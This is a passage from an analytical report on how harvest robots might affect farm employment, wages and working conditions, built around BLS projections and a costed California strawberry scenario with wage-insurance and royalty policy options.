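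One group of researchers rated pickers, machine operators and sorters as 59 per cent susceptible to automation, compared with 22 per cent for jobs such as agricultural engineer. These ratings describe what machines might be able to do rather than predict job losses, since a robot that can pick a strawberry may still be too slow to replace a picker.

Apicella lists only four of the studies as examining individual farms or workers. Many of the others are broad overviews, and two mainly describe software for managing farm tasks. The sample also includes the 2022 paper by Charlton and colleagues and Sparrow and Howard's essay, so the review isn't independent support for either side. Apicella also misreports at least one result, writing that tractors in Zambia raised labour productivity by 25 per cent and reduced the need for traditional farm labour. Charlton and colleagues report that yields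 rose by 25 per cent and that farms appear to have hired more workers.

### The official American forecast

The US government expects only a small decline in farmworker jobs by 2035. These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Agricultural Workers*.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 | Median pay in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, nursery and greenhouse workers | 546,800 | −13,200 | $35,660 |
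| Workers with farm animals | 202,100 | −6,400 | $36,670 |
| Equipment operators | 66,900 | +5,700 | $41,730 |
| All agricultural workers | 831,900 | −13,300 | $35,890 |

The bureau expects automated tractors and robotic harvesters to create jobs for equipment operators, who earn about $6,000 a year more than crop workers. But the 5,700 extra operator jobs are only 29 per cent of the 19,600 that crop and animal workers would lose.

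It also projects 111,500 job openings a year, about 13 per cent of the workforce, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. Farms could therefore reduce employment quite quickly by not replacing those who leave. But the people leaving may not work on the farms that buy robots, and people who would have taken the vacant jobs still lose a chance of work.

### A scenario for strawberries

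Strawberries are a useful test because they need so much hand labour. *Sample Costs to Produce and Harvest Strawberries* (Bolda, Tourte and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical farm on California's Central Coast that harvests 9,000 eight-pound trays an acre, or about 81 tonnes a hectare. Picking and packing cost $4.80 a tray, and field labour costs $24.42 an hour, including payroll taxes and insurance. If harvest workers cost the same hourly amount, each fills about five trays an hour, which is within the study's range of three to eight.

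On that basis, harvesting takes about 1,770 hours an acre and all other work about 330, for a total of 2,100, or 64 hours per tonne. Lohmar, Hamilton and McCullough (2025), in *Can California's Fruit and Vegetable Industry Survive Higher Wages and Increasing Imports?*, give 2,104 hours for the harvest alone, but they seem to have counted packaging and other harvest costs as labour.

Labour accounts for about $5.72 of the $12.52 cost of producing a tray. In the table, total labour is labour per tonne multiplied by the number of tonnes. The table assumes that the machine is free and that growers cut their $11 price by the full saving. The last column assumes a price elasticity of demand of 1, meaning that sales rise by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent cut in price. This elasticity is a guess.

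| Cut in labour per tonne | Output growth needed to keep jobs | Price cut | Elasticity needed to keep jobs | Jobs left out of 100 if elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 10% | 2.4 | 88 |
| 50% | 100% | 26% | 3.8 | 63 |

Employment would hold up only if shoppers responded very strongly to lower prices. If shops charge twice what growers receive and pass on the same saving in dollars, the retail price falls by half the percentage, so the demand elasticity needed doubles to 4.8 or 7.7. Any machine cost raises it further.

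Growers might not cut prices at all. The farm in the study loses $1.52 on every tray. A 20 per cent cut in labour would save $1.14 a tray, which wouldn't eliminate the loss, while a 50 per cent cut would save $2.86 and make the farm profitable. Automation could then save jobs by keeping the farm open. Lohmar and colleagues report that imports are growing for all nine of the Californian crops they studied, including strawberries, so farms that don't automate could realistically close.

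Cutting total labour by 20 per cent would require saving about 24 per cent of harvest hours, close to the top of Stavros Vougioukas's estimate for machines that help pickers. A 50 per cent cut would require saving 59 per cent of harvest hours, more than he thinks picking robots might replace. Delbridge (2021), in *Robotic strawberry harvest is promising but will need improved technology*, concluded that picking robots would be profitable on large farms only if they performed better and wages rose. The 2026 field tests described earlier suggest the robots are still too slow.

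If such robots did arrive, job losses could easily exceed the official forecast. California had 46,729 acres of strawberries in 2022. At 2,100 hours of labour an acre, the crop needs the equivalent of about 47,000 full-time workers. Cutting that by 37 per cent would eliminate about 17,000 jobs, more than the projected fall for all American farmworkers.

### Layoffs or unfilled posts?

Whether falling employment means layoffs depends on how many people still want the work:

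people who lose work = workers available − jobs left.

A negative result gives the number of jobs left unfilled. California's agricultural workforce shrank by 28 per cent between 2012 and 2022, according to Lohmar and colleagues. Suppose strawberry farms start with 100 jobs and 100 workers, and over ten years the number of available workers stays the same, falls by 10 per cent or falls by 28 per cent.

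| Workers available after ten years | Labour per tonne cut by 20% (88 jobs) | Labour per tonne cut by 50% (63 jobs) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 lose work | 37 lose work |
| 90 | 2 lose work | 27 lose work |
| 72 | 16 posts unfilled | 9 lose work |

With 72 workers available, farms would still compete for staff after the smaller labour saving, which should push wages up. The larger saving would leave more workers than jobs and should push wages down, so a robot that saves enough labour can lower wages even where there was a severe labour shortage before.

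Job losses also depend on how quickly the robots spread. If they took two years instead of ten and the workforce shrank at the same rate, about 94 workers would still be available for the 63 jobs, and 31 would lose work instead of 9.

Some of the 28 per cent decline may reflect lower demand from farms rather than fewer people wanting farm work. Future supply is uncertain too. Charlton and colleagues report that Mexico's farm labour supply is falling by about 155,000 people a year, as rural families have fewer children, stay in school longer and find other jobs. This will probably worsen the labour shortage on American farms. But growers can still recruit guest workers, and could stop inviting them back if robots reduced the need for them.

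### Who gains and who loses

Older pickers have the most to lose if robots spread quickly. Someone about to retire may be barely affected, but a 55-year-old who needs another ten years of wages has little time to learn a new trade. Studies in Apicella's review find that older workers are less likely to retrain, and that poor digital skills make retraining harder. Farm employers in Sweden's Uppsala region said they would hire migrants who already knew how to operate advanced equipment, which most newcomers presumably don't.

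Supervisors may not benefit from automation. On the strawberry farm, a foreman manages one or more crews of 35 pickers. If the farm needs half as many crews, it needs fewer foremen, unless it retrains them to oversee robots. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry* lists average growth for farm supervisors between 2024 and 2034 and a decline for workers who grade and sort produce.

Technicians should gain more clearly. CropWatch's *How Agri-Tech Is Reshaping Labor Demand in Nebraska Agriculture* describes a shift from repetitive work towards troubleshooting and interpreting data. But one technician can serve many farms, so there won't be a technician job for every displaced picker.

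The first growers to use a good robot can earn more while crop prices are still high. Once most growers have one, prices fall, and those who couldn't afford the machine, likely the smaller farms, are worse off than before. *Automation or Augmentation?*, by Hankins, Kim and Villacis, reports that 68 per cent of large American family farms use yield monitors, yield maps or soil maps, compared with 13 per cent of small ones. Contractors could narrow the gap, as they did with spray drones.

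Landowners gain if growers compete for flat fields where robots work well. Rent in the strawberry study is $3,200 an acre, or 36 cents a tray, so it could rise substantially even if landowners captured only a small part of the labour saving. Owners of steep or awkward land could lose tenants.

Consumers gain only if prices fall. If growers and shops passed on all the savings from a 50 per cent cut in labour, strawberries would cost about 36 cents a pound less. That would save each household little, while a picker could lose a whole season's pay.

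### Heat, injury, pace and monitoring

Automation can make farm work safer and more comfortable by taking people out of the sun and reducing bending and lifting. But robots that pick only the easy fruit leave workers with what is harder to pick, and a machine that runs all night may need someone to stay up and watch it.

Mechanisation doesn't always reduce injuries. Apicella cites a study of nurseries and greenhouses where it reduced physical strain but machine-related injuries rose, particularly soon after farms adopted the equipment. Workers suffered sprains, cuts and muscle fatigue. A farm that judges a machine by its first season may therefore overestimate its long-term danger, though workers still need protection during that season.

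Machines can also make the work more intense. Walking to the end of a row with a full tray gives a picker's back a short rest. A robot that carries the tray is meant to make the job easier, but it leaves the picker stooping for more of the day.

The tray robot tracks pickers wirelessly, which could also show the employer how fast each person works and when they stop. Sparrow and Howard warn that robots could increase surveillance and pressure to work faster, and leave workers with less say in how they do the job. Horticultural workers in a German study reported less physical strain but more worry about unreliable equipment and loss of control.

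Choices Magazine's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Digital Agriculture* also raises the possibility that workers will lose practical skills that future innovation depends on. A picker who notices disease while handling a plant may be hard to replace with a camera trained only to detect ripe fruit.

### Policies for displaced workers

Most proposals include retraining. Hankins and colleagues recommend public courses, better internet access and stronger extension services, which give farmers practical advice. The evidence in Apicella's review is encouraging but doesn't cover displaced pickers. Students at a Russian agricultural university had high employment rates after a programme that combined technical training with links to farms. In the European Union, agriculture grew faster where employers invested more in digital training, though this may be because growing businesses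 can afford to train people.

Interest in training among people in California's Central Valley suggests that courses would attract students. But because so few technical jobs are available, the courses should also prepare workers for jobs outside farming.

Wage insurance would help people who find another job but earn less. A government might pay half the difference for a limited time. A crop worker who moved from a job paying $35,660 to one paying $30,000 would receive $2,830 a year. Paying this to 17,000 people would cost about $48 million a year. By comparison, halving the labour on California's strawberry farms would save growers about $1.2 billion a year, before the cost of the robots.

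Such a scheme would be affordable, but there seems to be no evidence of how it would work for farmworkers. It would do nothing for people who couldn't find a job, and seasonal workers with several employers might struggle to prove what they had lost. It would also miss many of those most at risk if it excluded guest workers and people without legal status.

Consulting workers costs much less. University of Wisconsin–Madison Extension's *Balancing Technology and People* encourages farms to consider, before automating jobs, how to involve workers and whether the aim is to eliminate jobs or make existing workers more productive. Workers may spot problems that engineers miss. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues more generally that collective bargaining and worker participation can influence pay, staffing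 and surveillance. Neither source offers evidence from farms that consultation saves jobs. Consultation probably does more for working conditions, because growers who consult their workers can still hire fewer of them the next year.

Governments could also attach conditions to public research money. Charlton and colleagues' warning about subsidies also covers public investment in harvest automation where harvest workers are plentiful, but they think blocking automation would keep farms uncompetitive and wages low. Public support doesn't guarantee that farmers will use a machine. Governments and donors supplied tractors to African countries in three waves between 1945 and 1981, but relatively few farmers adopted them, partly because labour was cheap.

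Labour conditions are difficult to predict when research begins. Work on the tomato harvester started 15 years before growers lost the braceros. A requirement that applied when a machine reached the market would avoid some of this guesswork. For example, a public university could charge a royalty on each robot and use the money to compensate displaced workers. In the strawberry scenario, 4 per cent of the growers' labour saving would cover the $48 million for wage insurance.
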